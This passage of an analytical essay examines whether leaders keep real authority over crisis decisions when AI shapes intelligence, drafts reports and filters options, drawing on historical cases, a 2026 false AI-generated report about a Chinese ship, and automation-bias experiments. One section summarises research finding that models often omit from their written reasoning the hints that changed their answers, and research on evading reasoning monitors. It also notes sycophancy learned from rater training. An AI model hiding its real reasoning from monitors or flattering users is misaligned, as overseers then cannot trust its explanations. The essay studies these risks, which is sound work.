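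Obama could not check the intelligence himself, but he could ask why his advisers disagreed. Morell explained that they had all seen the same material and differed because of their past experience. His own experience of the mistaken judgements on Iraq had made him cautious, while the team leader had spent years on the search and might have been too attached to it. A president can weigh explanations like these without knowing how to read satellite images. Obama also had time for roughly 40 intelligence reviews. Of the historical cases, this one probably best supports the view that a leader can keep real authority over a decision while depending on intelligence he or she can't verify.

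If one AI system had combined the evidence and reported 69%, Obama would have had a clearer number but less idea of whom to distrust. Friedman and Zeckhauser would accept part of that trade-off because they want analysts, not presidents, to combine the evidence. They also want analysts to say separately how far the estimate might move with more information, which would help a leader decide whether to act or wait. AI could be better than people at this because staff can delete a report from a model's input and rerun the analysis, whereas an analyst can't forget a report after reading it.

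Intelligence agencies already have standards for stating uncertainty, because people interpret ordinary words differently. *Words of estimative probability* describes a 1951 CIA paper that called a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who helped run the office responsible, took this to mean about 65%. When he asked members of the agency's estimates board, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. American agencies later adopted a scale of seven terms from "remote" to "almost certainly", along with ratings of low, medium or high confidence for the quality of the information. British analysts have a similar scale, the Probability Yardstick, and a separate rating of analytical confidence. These standards help a leader understand what the analysts believe, but not whether they are right. A model can use the same vocabulary even if its probabilities are unreliable.

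### Questioning and punishing advisers

An analyst who misleads a president can, unlike a model, lose their job, and may be more careful as a result. A leader can also call the analyst in and ask awkward questions. Goldman and Hardwig both treat evidence about an expert's motives as some of the most useful a layman can get. Goldman cites a review of cancer drug studies in which 38% of those with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Leaders have long experience of ambitious officials, but much less of the dispositions that a vendor's training gives a model.

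But fear of punishment can also make advice worse. From the late 1970s the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, used a computer model called VRYAN to help judge whether the United States might launch a surprise nuclear attack. *The Soviet "War Scare"*, a declassified 1990 report by the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, describes how the model worked. It combined some 40,000 weighted items of military, economic and political data into a score for Soviet power, with American power set at 100. Soviet officials considered 60 a safe score, but by 1984 the score had fallen to 45. Moscow also told KGB officers abroad to look for signs of war preparations. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, said that he and his colleagues didn't believe an attack was coming but sent alarming reports because Moscow had asked for them.

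VRYAN was much simpler than a modern AI system, and its builders could in principle have looked up every weight. But checking the weights would not have shown Soviet leaders whether they were correct, or that officers who doubted the threat were supplying evidence for it. Being able to inspect a system is therefore not enough to give leaders real authority. Historians still disagree about how frightened the Soviet leadership was, and no Soviet attack followed, so the case is poor evidence that the model controlled anyone's decision. It does show that people's fear for their careers corrupted the information around a computer model, and that the model could not detect this.

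Human and machine weaknesses can also combine. During the war with Iran in spring 2026, an intelligence report warned that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme, according to Lillis and Cohen (2026) in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. The American military prepared to board the ship, but an analyst using AI had misidentified the cargo. Keating (2026) recounts in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* that aircraft were already in the air when someone found the mistake, and that one source thought the incident "almost started a war". The story rests on four anonymous sources, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026).

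The public and outside experts don't know how the analyst used AI or how the error was discovered, so the incident can't show that AI caused a mistake a person would have avoided. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who now runs crisis simulations at Stanford, told Keating that there had always been bad intelligence officers who passed on claims without asking where the data came from. But "with AI, it's so much easier to be confident in the assessment", she said, and harder to see the sources. If she is right, the analyst can still answer questions and face punishment, but may be less able to explain where the assessment came from.

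### Stated reasons and real ones

Staff can question a model too, and it will not get tired or take offence, but its explanation may leave out what produced the answer. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects the process the model actually used. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) added hints to multiple-choice questions and looked at the cases in which a hint changed the model's answer. In those cases, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only 25% of the time, and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. Both mentioned it less often on harder questions.

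These models are old by the standards of late 2026, and a model can easily use a hint without writing it down. *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons, Jenner and colleagues, 2025) studied tasks that were too hard for a model to do without writing out its steps. On those tasks, the models had difficulty hiding what they were doing from another system that read their reasoning. A strategic assessment probably includes both work that requires written steps and work that doesn't. Estimating how long a rival would need to move three divisions takes several steps, and staff can follow them. The judgement that the rival intends to use those divisions could rest on something the model never writes down.

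People don't report their reasoning faithfully either. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues argue in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2018) that critics hold AI to an unrealistically high standard because they overestimate how transparent people are. A loan officer may decide within seconds based on an applicant's clothes, then give a respectable reason and sincerely believe it. We accept such reasons from officials without asking what their brains did. Zerilli and colleagues think AI systems should give the same everyday kind of reasons, and that explaining a system's inner workings would often be useless to the person who asked.

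In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill breaks this argument into two claims: that opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision-makers, and that, if so, it is a mistake to be concerned that AI should be more transparent. Someone could accept the first claim and still reject the second. In *Algorithmic and human decision making*, Günther and Kasirzadeh go further and argue that algorithms should meet a higher standard than people in some situations.

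It seems reasonable for a leader in a crisis to hold AI to a higher standard than human advisers. The leader needs to catch bad advice, and transparency is one of several ways to do that. With human advisers, the leader can also draw on years of acquaintance, knowledge of their rivalries, and colleagues who saw the same evidence and reached another view. If an AI system offers less of this, it needs better explanations or better testing to compensate. One agency may also use the same model for hundreds of assessments, so a hidden flaw could affect all of them, while an analyst's blind spot affects only that analyst's work. Equal treatment could just as well mean demanding more from people, as Britain did of its analysts after Iraq.

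### Track records and proof checkers

Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence of whether to trust an expert. A novice in 2000 can't work out whether there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone in Santa Fe that day will be able to see whether the astronomers were right. Once experts have passed enough such tests, a novice can trust them on questions the novice still can't check.

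Strategic crises don't provide enough cases to test an AI system's reliability. To show with 95% confidence that a system is wrong less than 5% of the time, evaluators would need 59 independent cases in a row without an error. There have been far fewer serious confrontations between nuclear powers, and each was different. The results are also hard to interpret. If a president puts forces on alert after a warning and no attack comes, the warning may have been false, or the alert may have deterred the attack.

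Track records are also scarce for human analysts. Friedman and Zeckhauser report that some people are consistently better than others at political forecasting, but that agencies' methods for scoring their own analysts were underdeveloped. AI is easier to test, because evaluators can give one model thousands of forecasting questions and score every answer. Erskine and Miller mention reported trials of systems for predicting attacks, including work by contractors with US special forces. An insurgent group that attacks often could provide enough cases for a useful record of such a system's accuracy, but it is less clear that success there carries over to predicting a nuclear power's intentions. Past crises are poor tests for language models because the training data usually includes the outcomes, and each new version of a model needs its own track record.

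People can rely on an AI system's answer without following its reasoning if they have another way to check it, as they do in mathematics. AI systems now write proofs that the computer program Lean can check. Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms and from results it has already checked, so nobody needs to understand the proof or trust the system that wrote it. People still have to make sure that the statement in Lean is the one they wanted to prove, but this is usually far easier than following a long proof.

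No such program exists for the claim that a rival is bluffing. A government can check parts of an assessment, such as whether an intercept exists and whether the translation and arithmetic are right. Some of these checks might have caught the error about the Chinese ship. But an assessment can pass them all and still be wrong about what the rival will do.

Presidents could not redo the analysis before AI and can't now, so the argument from continuity is right about the leader's own position. But it is incomplete, because whatever real authority leaders had depended on people further down the chain who had the evidence, could disagree for different reasons and were familiar enough for a leader to judge. AI doesn't have to remove any of this. If an analyst uses a model to search more documents and then reads the ones it finds, the leader is no worse off. If the analyst passes on a conclusion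 that nobody can trace, the leader loses a check that was still present in the bin Laden debate but already largely missing in the Curveball case.

### What British officials asked for

Hughes and colleagues studied how senior officials react when analysis comes from AI. Britain's Joint Intelligence Organisation and its signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, commissioned the work from the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) at the Alan Turing Institute. Between June 2023 and January 2024, the researchers consulted 30 analysts and other officials in interviews and focus groups. They also ran an exercise in which 16 senior officials had to respond to a threat to an election using output from a fictional AI classifier.

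The officials examined the AI material much more sceptically than they usually examine intelligence. All of them were uncomfortable with results that nobody could interpret, and they wanted other sources to confirm those results. They trusted AI more to detect an event than to work out why it had happened. They would have used the material to start an investigation, but not as the sole basis for a high-stakes decision. Technical knowledge varied a lot, and those who had it dominated the discussion. One participant admitted to knowing too little about AI to feel able to decide.

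This is evidence that leaders will not automatically accept whatever a computer produces. But the officials knew that researchers were watching, that the system was fictional, and that no real election was at risk. They also knew that the material came from AI, and in practice officials might know little more than that. Most of those consulted thought a finished assessment would usually need to say only that AI had played a part, since the analyst remains responsible for its accuracy. Hughes and colleagues suggest that analysts reduce a model's technical measures to accuracy and consistency over time, then combine these into a single rating that feeds into the usual statements of probability and confidence. A minister could read the result easily but could not tell whether the doubt came from a weak source or a weak model.

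The study recommended standard wording for AI's limitations, technical annexes for readers who want them, formal accreditation of AI systems, and short expert briefings just before major decisions. In October 2024 the White House issued a framework for AI in national security that addressed part of this problem. It barred agencies from circulating analysis based solely on AI output unless it carried a warning saying so. The word "solely" left a large gap, because a report that an analyst had lightly edited might need no warning. According to Keating, after the school strike in Minab, Palantir changed its Maven targeting system to review the underlying intelligence again before making recommendations. That could catch outdated data, but it is not an independent check.

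Hughes and colleagues expect officials to ask for less assurance as they get used to AI, and think the expert briefings may eventually become unnecessary. That would be sensible if the systems had by then built up a good record of judging a rival's intentions. But officials could also relax because they use AI every day for other things, and stop asking for confirmation from other sources without having learned anything about how well the systems make such judgements.

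## How evidence and options are shaped before the leader decides

Before a leader decides, staff or software select the evidence, rank it, draft the memo and list the options. If AI does most of this work, leaders could lose real authority well before the decision, because they would be free to choose, but only from what the system had included. Officials can ask for confirmation from other sources only if they know those sources exist.

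Niu draws on the history of imperial China to argue that leaders can keep *auctoritas*, or formal authority, while losing *potestas*, the capacity to process the information that governing requires. Emperors always had formal authority, but they could not observe a large territory or review every report, appointment and tax question themselves, so this capacity passed to the officials who handled the paperwork. These officials could control a great deal without overthrowing the emperor. Niu calls this the "Chancellor Trap" and thinks modern leaders could fall into it by relying on AI systems that search, summarise and draft.

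*Potestas* is not quite the same as real authority. A leader who reads one report in fifty has little capacity to process information, but may still have real authority if someone will catch the mistakes of the people who wrote the other forty-nine.

### Three cases from imperial China

Niu takes one mechanism from each of three dynasties. The Qin case concerns punishment for dissent. In the third century BC, the chancellor Zhao Gao brought a deer before the emperor and called it a horse. The emperor laughed and asked the officials around him what it was. Some kept quiet, some said it was a horse, and some said it was a deer. Zhao Gao later had those who said "deer" prosecuted. Everyone had known it was a deer, but every official learned that contradicting the chancellor was dangerous, and accurate reports stopped reaching the throne.

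Niu compares Zhao Gao's intimidation of officials to a common way of training language models, in which people rate a model's answers and the training favours the kind they rate highly. If raters like agreement, the model learns to agree. This is the loosest of Niu's three analogies, because Zhao Gao, the chancellor, frightened officials into agreeing with him, whereas a model trained this way tends to agree with its user, who corresponds to the emperor. Niu briefly mentions a closer parallel, an official who keeps quiet for fear of looking obstructive. An analyst who doubts a system's output could easily be in that position.

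The Tang case concerns routing, or control over which documents reach the ruler and when. After the eighth-century An Lushan rebellion, the emperors wanted orders to reach regional commanders faster than the civil service could deliver them, so they used palace eunuchs as messengers. Over time the eunuchs gained the power to send some reports ahead and hold others back. This let them influence decisions without forging anything, since a report of famine couldn't affect the emperor's decision to approve a military campaign if it arrived afterward.

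Retrieval-augmented generation lets a language model answer questions from an organisation's own files. The software turns the question and every document into lists of numbers and scores each document by how closely its numbers match the question's. It passes only the few highest-scoring documents to the model, which writes its answer from them.

Suppose an agency holds 200 reports on a rival's troop movements, half suggesting an attack and half an exercise. An aide asks for signs that the rival is preparing to attack, and the system retrieves 20 reports. If the wording of the request makes the system three times as likely to retrieve a report suggesting an attack as one suggesting an exercise, about 15 of the 20 will suggest an attack. The leader then sees three times as many reports suggesting an attack as an exercise, although the full record is evenly split. All 20 reports are genuine,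 so checking the citations would not expose the problem. Newer systems can search repeatedly and look for contrary evidence, which would help, but staff may have to think to ask for it.

The Ming case shows how drafting can shape a leader's decisions. In 1380 the Hongwu Emperor abolished the post of prime minister to keep all executive power for himself, but this left him with more paperwork than one person could handle. The Grand Secretariat developed to handle this work. Its secretaries attached a slip of paper with a proposed reply to each incoming document, and the emperor, who alone could use the vermilion brush, approved the draft or wrote something else. According to the dynasty's official history, "whatever the Cabinet proposes, the Emperor approves".

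Like the secretaries' slip, a language model's draft is easier to approve than to redo. Niu's modern example is *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 American court case in which a lawyer filed a brief containing precedents that ChatGPT had made up. Most commentators blamed the lawyer's incompetence, but Niu blames how much easier it is to accept a fluent draft than to look up every citation. Both explanations seem plausible, but the false precedents were exposed in court, where the other side had every reason to look them up. A draft is more dangerous if it goes to a leader whose advisers have no such reason to check it.

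The history shows that these mechanisms are possible, but not how common they are. Niu chose the three dynasties because each isolates one mechanism, and did not compare them with cases where emperors used secretaries and stayed in control. The line about the Ming emperor is also ambiguous, because an emperor who approves every draft may have lost control of his secretaries, or they may have learned exactly what he would accept.

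### Digital government and recorded AI failures

Niu also looks for signs of the problem in modern data, on the hypothesis that governments with smooth digital procedures absorb AI failures internally, so fewer become public. The panel covers ten advanced industrial democracies from 2016 to 2024. The main outcome is whether the AI Incident Database, which collects failures from press reports and investigations, recorded any incident for a country in a given year. The main predictor is the country's score in the previous year on a United Nations index of online public services, which runs from 0 to 1. The analysis compares each country with itself over time and allows for a steady trend across the years.

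When a country's online services score rose by 0.1, its chance of having any recorded incident fell by about 10 percentage points. This estimate is imprecise because it covers only ten countries, and the 95% interval runs from a fall of about 21 points to a rise of about 1. A different statistical model gave a result in the same direction that was significant at the 5% level, but it could use only the six countries that had incidents in some years and none in others. Online services had no clear relation to the number of incidents per million people.

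In the abstract, Niu attributes the lower visibility to "state capacity and digitalization", which goes further than these results support. The other measure of capacity, a score for education and skills, is used only in a model of how many AI workers a country has, not in the models of incidents.

Another problem is that the UN publishes its index every two years, so a yearly panel has to fill in the years between. Niu describes the model of incident numbers as covering only cases where an incident became public, but it has the same 80 observations as the model of whether there was any incident. It therefore seems to include years with no public incident, which makes it harder to conclude that digital government affects whether failures become public but not how many there are.

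We would learn little about presidents even from a precise result. The index measures services such as those citizens use to deal with public offices, not whether AI drafts a leader's briefings. The incident database also includes failures of companies' products, which a government's internal procedures would often have no chance to absorb. And better-run governments may simply have fewer failures. Niu concedes this and calls the problem "observational equivalence", meaning that a bureaucracy that solves its problems has the same clean record as one that hides them.

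Niu replies that a clean record has sometimes hidden serious harm. The Dutch tax authority used an algorithm to flag possible fraud in childcare benefits, and it counted dual nationality as a sign of risk. Officials could in theory review each file, but in practice families could not get rid of a high-risk label. In Australia, the "Robodebt" scheme automatically raised debts against welfare recipients and left them to prove the debts wrong. Niu argues that it also shielded the cabinet from the effects of its own policy, until the scale of the harm forced a royal commission. These cases show that bad news can take a long time to reach the top of a highly digital government. But Niu picked them because they became scandals, and neither involved a crisis in which a leader had only hours to decide.

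### Options that never reach the leader

Military officers worry about a similar problem in decisions that must be made much faster. *The Triage Trap* (Talbert, 2026) describes AI-enabled workflows that determine which options a commander sees. Talbert, a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist, opens with a scenario in which aircraft have minutes of fuel left and the system has highlighted a single building on a screen. The commander can approve or refuse the strike, but the system has already discarded the other targets and the other explanations of what the building might be.

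Automation bias is a different mistake, in which the person sees the alternatives but gives the computer's choice too much weight. Talbert's example is the Patriot missile crews of 2003, who trusted the system's classification of aircraft even though they had human observations that contradicted it. This contributed to the shooting down of two friendly aircraft.

For a leader who chooses from a list, the difference can be written as

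P(leader picks the best option) = P(it is on the list) × P(leader picks it, if it is on the list).

Filtering makes the best option less likely to be on the leader's list, and bias makes the leader less likely to pick it if it is. Suppose the list includes the best option 60% of the time, and the leader picks it 90% of the time when it is there. The leader then chooses the best option 54% of the time, and perfect judgement would raise this only to 60%. If the list always included the best option but a biased leader picked it 60% of the time, better judgement could in principle raise the figure to 100%.

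Training people to be sceptical of computers can reduce bias, but it does not make them aware of options they have never heard of. Talbert therefore wants military doctrine to require systems to show competing hypotheses, alternative targets or the uncertainty in their results, even if this takes longer.

In practice, filtering and bias overlap. An option on page 40 of a briefing is technically available, but a president with ten minutes may never reach it. Talbert accepts that under time pressure some alternatives are present "only nominally". Software design also matters, because most people will approve a target if approving it takes one click and questioning it takes five.

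Talbert extends the argument to crisis decisions, but a president's options are probably harder to restrict than a commander's. A commander may have no way to know about a building that isn't on the screen, while a president knows without any software that he or she can wait, call the rival leader or ask for more choices. A detailed option, such as a blockade using only the ships already in the area, is easier to miss because somebody has to work out that it is feasible. Evidence is even easier to miss, since a president can't ask for a report that nobody has mentioned.

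Rivals can exploit the way AI ranks evidence. Talbert took part in a training exercise in which the side playing the enemy used AI to watch a hotel's cameras. A participant from the other side left through a side exit with head lowered and in a simple disguise. The system did not malfunction, but it ranked that camera's footage below more promising matches. When another sensor suggested that the person had gone, an analyst rewound the footage and recognised the participant's uneven walk. The analyst was able to catch the mistake because a separate sensor had raised doubt and the low-ranked footage had been kept.

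### The Chinese ship

AI both assembled the evidence and helped write the false report that nearly led American forces to board a Chinese ship in spring 2026. CNN published the story by Lillis and Cohen on 18 September, and other outlets have relied on it. A summary by Menon (2026), in *AI-generated report nearly sparked US military action against China*, gives more detail than Keating did about how the analyst used AI:

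1. US Special Operations Command Pacific, based in Hawaii, supplied intelligence related to the ship's manifest, the list of what it was carrying.
2. An analyst at US Special Operations Command used a chatbot to examine it. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence and wrongly concluded that the cargo was linked to a nuclear weapons programme.
3. The analyst used AI again to turn this conclusion into a standard intelligence report, which then circulated through military channels.
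4. American forces prepared to intercept the ship. Two of CNN's sources said armed personnel were getting ready to board, and two others said military aircraft were already in the air.
5. Shortly before the operation was due to begin, officials examined the intelligence more closely, discovered the use of AI and called the operation off.

Routing and drafting both seem to have contributed to the error. The chatbot determined how the sources were combined, and the second use of AI presented its conclusion as a standard intelligence report. Readers of such a report would normally assume that an analyst had weighed the evidence. Nothing in the public account suggests that anyone noticed the error and was afraid to mention it, so the case doesn't illustrate Niu's Qin mechanism.

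The incident also only partly fits the triage trap. Letting the ship pass was an obvious option throughout, and officials eventually took it. They seem to have lacked a competing explanation of the cargo until someone went back to the intelligence.

Several important facts are missing. CNN did not identify the chatbot and could not determine whether it was a commercial product or one built for the government, what the ship was carrying, or whether the cargo posed any threat. The description of the report as "entirely false" comes from a single source. It is unclear what prompted the closer look. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* credits a special operations analyst with discovering the use of AI, but this may be a muddled reference to the analyst who wrote the report. Menon does not say who approved the preparations, or whether the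 defence secretary or the president knew about them.

The incident could be seen as a near failure of control, because a chatbot's mistake passed through an analyst, a formal report and a military planning process, and officials caught it only when aircraft were in the air. It could also be seen as a success in which officials had real authority, because they went back to the underlying intelligence, recognised that the report was wrong and were able to stop the operation before anyone boarded the ship.

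Which reading is right depends mostly on why the officials looked again. If every plan to board a Chinese ship triggers a fresh review of the intelligence, the safeguard worked, but if someone just happened to ask a good question, nobody may ask it next time. The second explanation is slightly more likely given the timing, since a routine review would make more sense before the aircraft took off.

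If the report had reached the president, he could have believed every word of it and still refused to act because he judged a clash with China too dangerous. To reject the report as false, he would have needed someone to ask how the analyst knew what was on the ship. Officials could have found the answer in the time available, but the report gave its readers no reason to ask, which was a greater weakness than the model's opacity.

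Pressure to work quickly probably made such a report more likely. According to The Jerusalem Post, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's January 2026 strategy promised to "eliminate bureaucratic barriers" and give three million civilian and military staff access to leading AI models. American officials told CNN that different parts of the government were using different tools under different safety standards. Defense One (2026) reported that in August Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of Special Operations Command, credited faster AI-enabled analysis with making possible missions that would have been impossible years ago. Bradley also warned that adversaries with simple AI tools were undermining leaders' confidence in digital information. *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026), an article in China's state-run Global Times, quotes the Fudan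 University scholar Shen Yi on the danger of putting speed before verification. The Global Times has an interest in embarrassing the Pentagon, but the criticism is fair.

The incident supports Niu's point about hidden failures better than the panel does. The military dealt with the error internally in the spring, and the public learned of it months later from anonymous sources. Mistakes that nobody catches are even less likely to become public, so outsiders can't use this case to estimate how often such checks succeed.

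### Filtering by staff and by software

Human staff have always filtered what leaders see, and no president could do the job without that filtering. Niu accepts that emperors always had intermediaries, and says what mattered was whether the emperors could still challenge and verify what they were sent. Talbert also says that the failure is old and that AI speeds it up.

One difference between human and AI filtering is that people who lose out when humans do the filtering tend to complain. A foreign minister whose proposal is missing from the memo can telephone the president, and an agency whose warning was cut can raise it at the next meeting. These complaints are often self-interested, but the leader learns from them that something was left out. If an AI search ranks a report twenty-first and passes on only the top twenty, the report's author may not know that the search took place.

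Software also has an advantage over staff because it can keep a full record of what it left out. A chief of staff is unlikely to write down every paper they didn't pass on. Niu proposes that every important AI output come with a file that separately lists the documents the model used, the documents the system retrieved but excluded, and the passages it cut for length. The file would give a standard reason for each exclusion, such as duplication or age. Reviewers could then look for patterns, such as the system regularly dropping reports from one agency, without access to the vendor's model.

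Niu designed this for legal research and welfare decisions, and a president in a crisis will not read a list of excluded documents. But officials could study the records from exercises and earlier crises, and change the system before the next crisis. During a crisis, staff could also run the opposite search. In the example of the 200 reports, a request for signs of an exercise might return 15 reports out of 20 that point to an exercise. They would then know that the answer depended on the wording of the question.

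Niu also proposes that every important draft come with a case against it and a record of how the disagreement was settled. This could help, but if the same model writes both sides from the same 20 reports, the criticism will have the same gaps as the draft. Talbert warns that people under pressure find ways around such procedures or follow them only superficially. An adviser with separate sources and a reason to disagree is harder to bypass, and could have asked about the ship's manifest before the aircraft took off.

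## Deference to machines under time pressure

An adviser with separate sources can protect a leader from a bad report only if the leader has time to consult that adviser. Many writers expect that leaders and their staff, when short of time, will accept whatever the computer recommends, including advice they would reject if they had an hour to think. The experiments support this less clearly than writers often assume, and in the best-known nuclear false alarms, people rejected the computers' warnings within minutes.

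### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a computer's output. It can lead to errors of commission, as when a duty officer believes an attack is under way only because missiles appear on a screen, and errors of omission, as when an officer ignores a suspicious radar track because the system hasn't flagged it. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a computer's advice even when it is better than the alternative.

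Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, define trusting a computer too much and trusting it too little relative to how reliable it is, so people who follow a computer closely aren't biased if it deserves that much trust. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, gives an example of sensible deference when there is almost no time. US Navy pilots keep their hands off the control stick while a catapult launches their F/A-18 from a carrier, because the flight computer sets the angle better than they can and correcting it makes a crash more likely. The Navy knows this from long experience of launches, but there is no comparable experience of nuclear crises.

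Under stress, people may trust a machine that is wrong, as the Patriot crews did in 2003, or override one that is right. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew overrode it under extreme stress.

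### How a deadline could increase deference

A short deadline could lead someone to defer to a machine's recommendation. The person sees the recommendation before having time to form a view, so it becomes an anchor, a starting point from which people tend to adjust too little. Accepting the recommendation takes no effort, but checking it means finding other evidence and keeping that evidence in mind, which is harder under stress because stress narrows attention and weakens working memory. If the deadline arrives before the person has finished checking, the recommendation is the only complete answer available.

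*From 911 to Hospital* (Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) collects evidence on stress and time pressure from emergency medicine and research on AI advice. In a simulated cardiac emergency, highly stressed paramedics still carried out well-rehearsed checklist actions, but they communicated less well and remembered less of the case. Other studies found that people rely more on AI suggestions when they have had little time to look at the problem beforehand, and follow them less blindly when they have enough time after seeing them. By analogy, a president who has rehearsed ordering a strike but not questioning a warning might manage only to order the strike.

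People can also defer heavily without a deadline. Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for accepting an AI's answer without deliberating. They gave 359 people seven puzzles, each with an obvious but wrong answer. Two-thirds of the participants could consult an AI assistant, which was secretly set to give the right answer to some puzzles and the obvious wrong answer to others. People without the assistant solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those who had it solved 71.0% when its answer was right and 31.5% when its answer was wrong. When they consulted it, they followed its wrong answers about 80% of the time. Average confidence was 77% with the assistant and 65% without it, even though about half of its answers were wrong. Shaw and Nave report that cognitive surrender persisted in a further experiment with time pressure.

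### Experiments that vary the time available

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, isolated the effect of a deadline on experts. They asked 28 pathology professionals, most with more than 15 years' experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. The participants first worked alone, then repeated the task two weeks later with an AI's estimates. In each round, they had only ten seconds per image for half the images.

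| | No deadline | Ten seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Average error working alone, in percentage points | 13.6 | 15.3 |
| Average error with AI | 11.7 | 12.2 |
| Reliance on the AI (0 = ignored it, 1 = adopted its estimate) | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Share of AI-assisted estimates in which wrong advice overturned a correct judgement | 7% | 7% |
| Average error in those cases | 19.4 | 27.8 |

The deadline made the experts rely on the AI slightly more, but it didn't make wrong advice overturn their correct judgements more often. When this did happen, their errors were larger under the deadline, but that comparison includes only 19 cases with the deadline and 19 without it, so the difference could easily be chance. On average, the experts were more accurate with the AI and a ten-second deadline than with no AI and no deadline. A hospital would do well to use this system when time is short, even though it sometimes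 misleads people who were right.

Rosbach and colleagues note that earlier studies disagree on whether time pressure increases or decreases reliance on automation. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reports a result more worrying for real authority. Participants who were short of time relied more on AI advice, became worse at telling good advice from bad, and were less accurate.

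Whether people see AI advice before or after giving their own answer may matter as much as the deadline. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) compares the two. It starts from the hypothesis that time pressure increases overreliance when the advice comes first, and cites earlier work in which people relied on the advice less if they had to answer first. Leaders in a crisis usually hear the recommendation before they have formed their own view.

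### Experiments on military decisions

Horowitz and Kahn studied 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by wing and tail shape, then identified ten aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. After most answers, they received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers decided at random whether the recommendation was right.

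People with the least background in AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn explain the pattern as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. A president who uses a chatbot every day but has seldom seen one fail might be near the level of experience at which reliance peaks. However, the figures include changes from a wrong answer to a right one, so they measure reliance rather than bias. They also can't show the effect of time pressure, because Horowitz and Kahn both shortened the time and made the images harder to read.

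Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin later gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 people from all nine countries in the earlier survey who were of similar age and had also attended university. Cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9% of the easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice, and the comparison group did so in 9.0%. Those percentages include rounds in which the AI was right. For rounds in which it was wrong, the rates estimated with a statistical model were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the comparison group.

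The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice about 45% of the time, which would make aversion far more common than automation bias. This figure is probably too high. Kahn and colleagues say they selected rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But the cadets' figures cover 516 rounds, and only about 524 would have included AI advice at all (236 cadets had five easier rounds each, and four in nine of those included advice). The analysis therefore seems to include nearly all the rounds with AI advice, and to count cadets who already agreed with correct advice as having rejected it.

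The lower rate of automation bias among cadets is more convincing, but the reason for it is uncertain. West Point teaches its cadets about AI, and they changed their answers nearly twice as often when they were told the adviser had been tested extensively as when they were told its testing was incomplete. They also scored higher than the public in the practice rounds, 77% compared with 52%, and took the survey three years later. Horowitz told Defense One that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now", according to *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026).

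The most direct evidence against strong deference comes from Israel. In *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Ryan Shandler, Yahli Shereshevsky and Michael Gross tested military personnel on a replica of a real targeting system. The two experiments had 2,015 participants in total, according to the abstract reprinted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Shereshevsky explains in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the AI system, especially if many civilians might die. This difference disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The researchers found no automation bias, though Shereshevsky warns against relying too much on a single study.

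Press reports from the war in Gaza suggested the opposite, with Israeli officers approving targets from the Lavender system in as little as 20 seconds. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports were probably wrong, and that the use of Lavender reflected how much uncertainty commanders had agreed to accept. If so, commanders had largely decided how far to trust the system before any officer looked at a target. A president could similarly inherit military procedures that specify how much weight to give a warning. Experiments on individual judgement would not detect the effect of such procedures.

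In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) studied people closer to national decisions. In October 2023, he asked officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges to rate their trust in AI-enabled military technologies in a hypothetical large war. He randomly varied nine features of each technology and converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. The highest level of civilian casualties reduced trust by 0.31 compared with the lowest. Maximum precision raised trust by 0.11 compared with moderate precision, and full autonomy lowered it by 0.09 compared with partial human control. International regulation raised trust by 0.09 compared with none, while rivals' use of the same technology made no clear difference.

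These officers' trust in AI had limits. One wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is", which is close to the definition of algorithm aversion. The study measured stated trust but not deference, since nobody in it had to accept or reject a recommendation. The officers were also rating technologies that the Army might use for strikes or intelligence collection, which differ from a system that advises a president. Lushenko acknowledges that the survey didn't reproduce the anxiety and lack of sleep of a real crisis.

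### The false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983

None of these experiments tested a head of government in a real crisis. Nuclear false alarms are better evidence of how people behave when they believe an attack may be under way, although most of the people who handled them were military officers.

Two of the best-known American cases involved NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command that watches for air and missile attacks. In the Soviet case, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at a bunker near Moscow that received data from a new satellite warning system.

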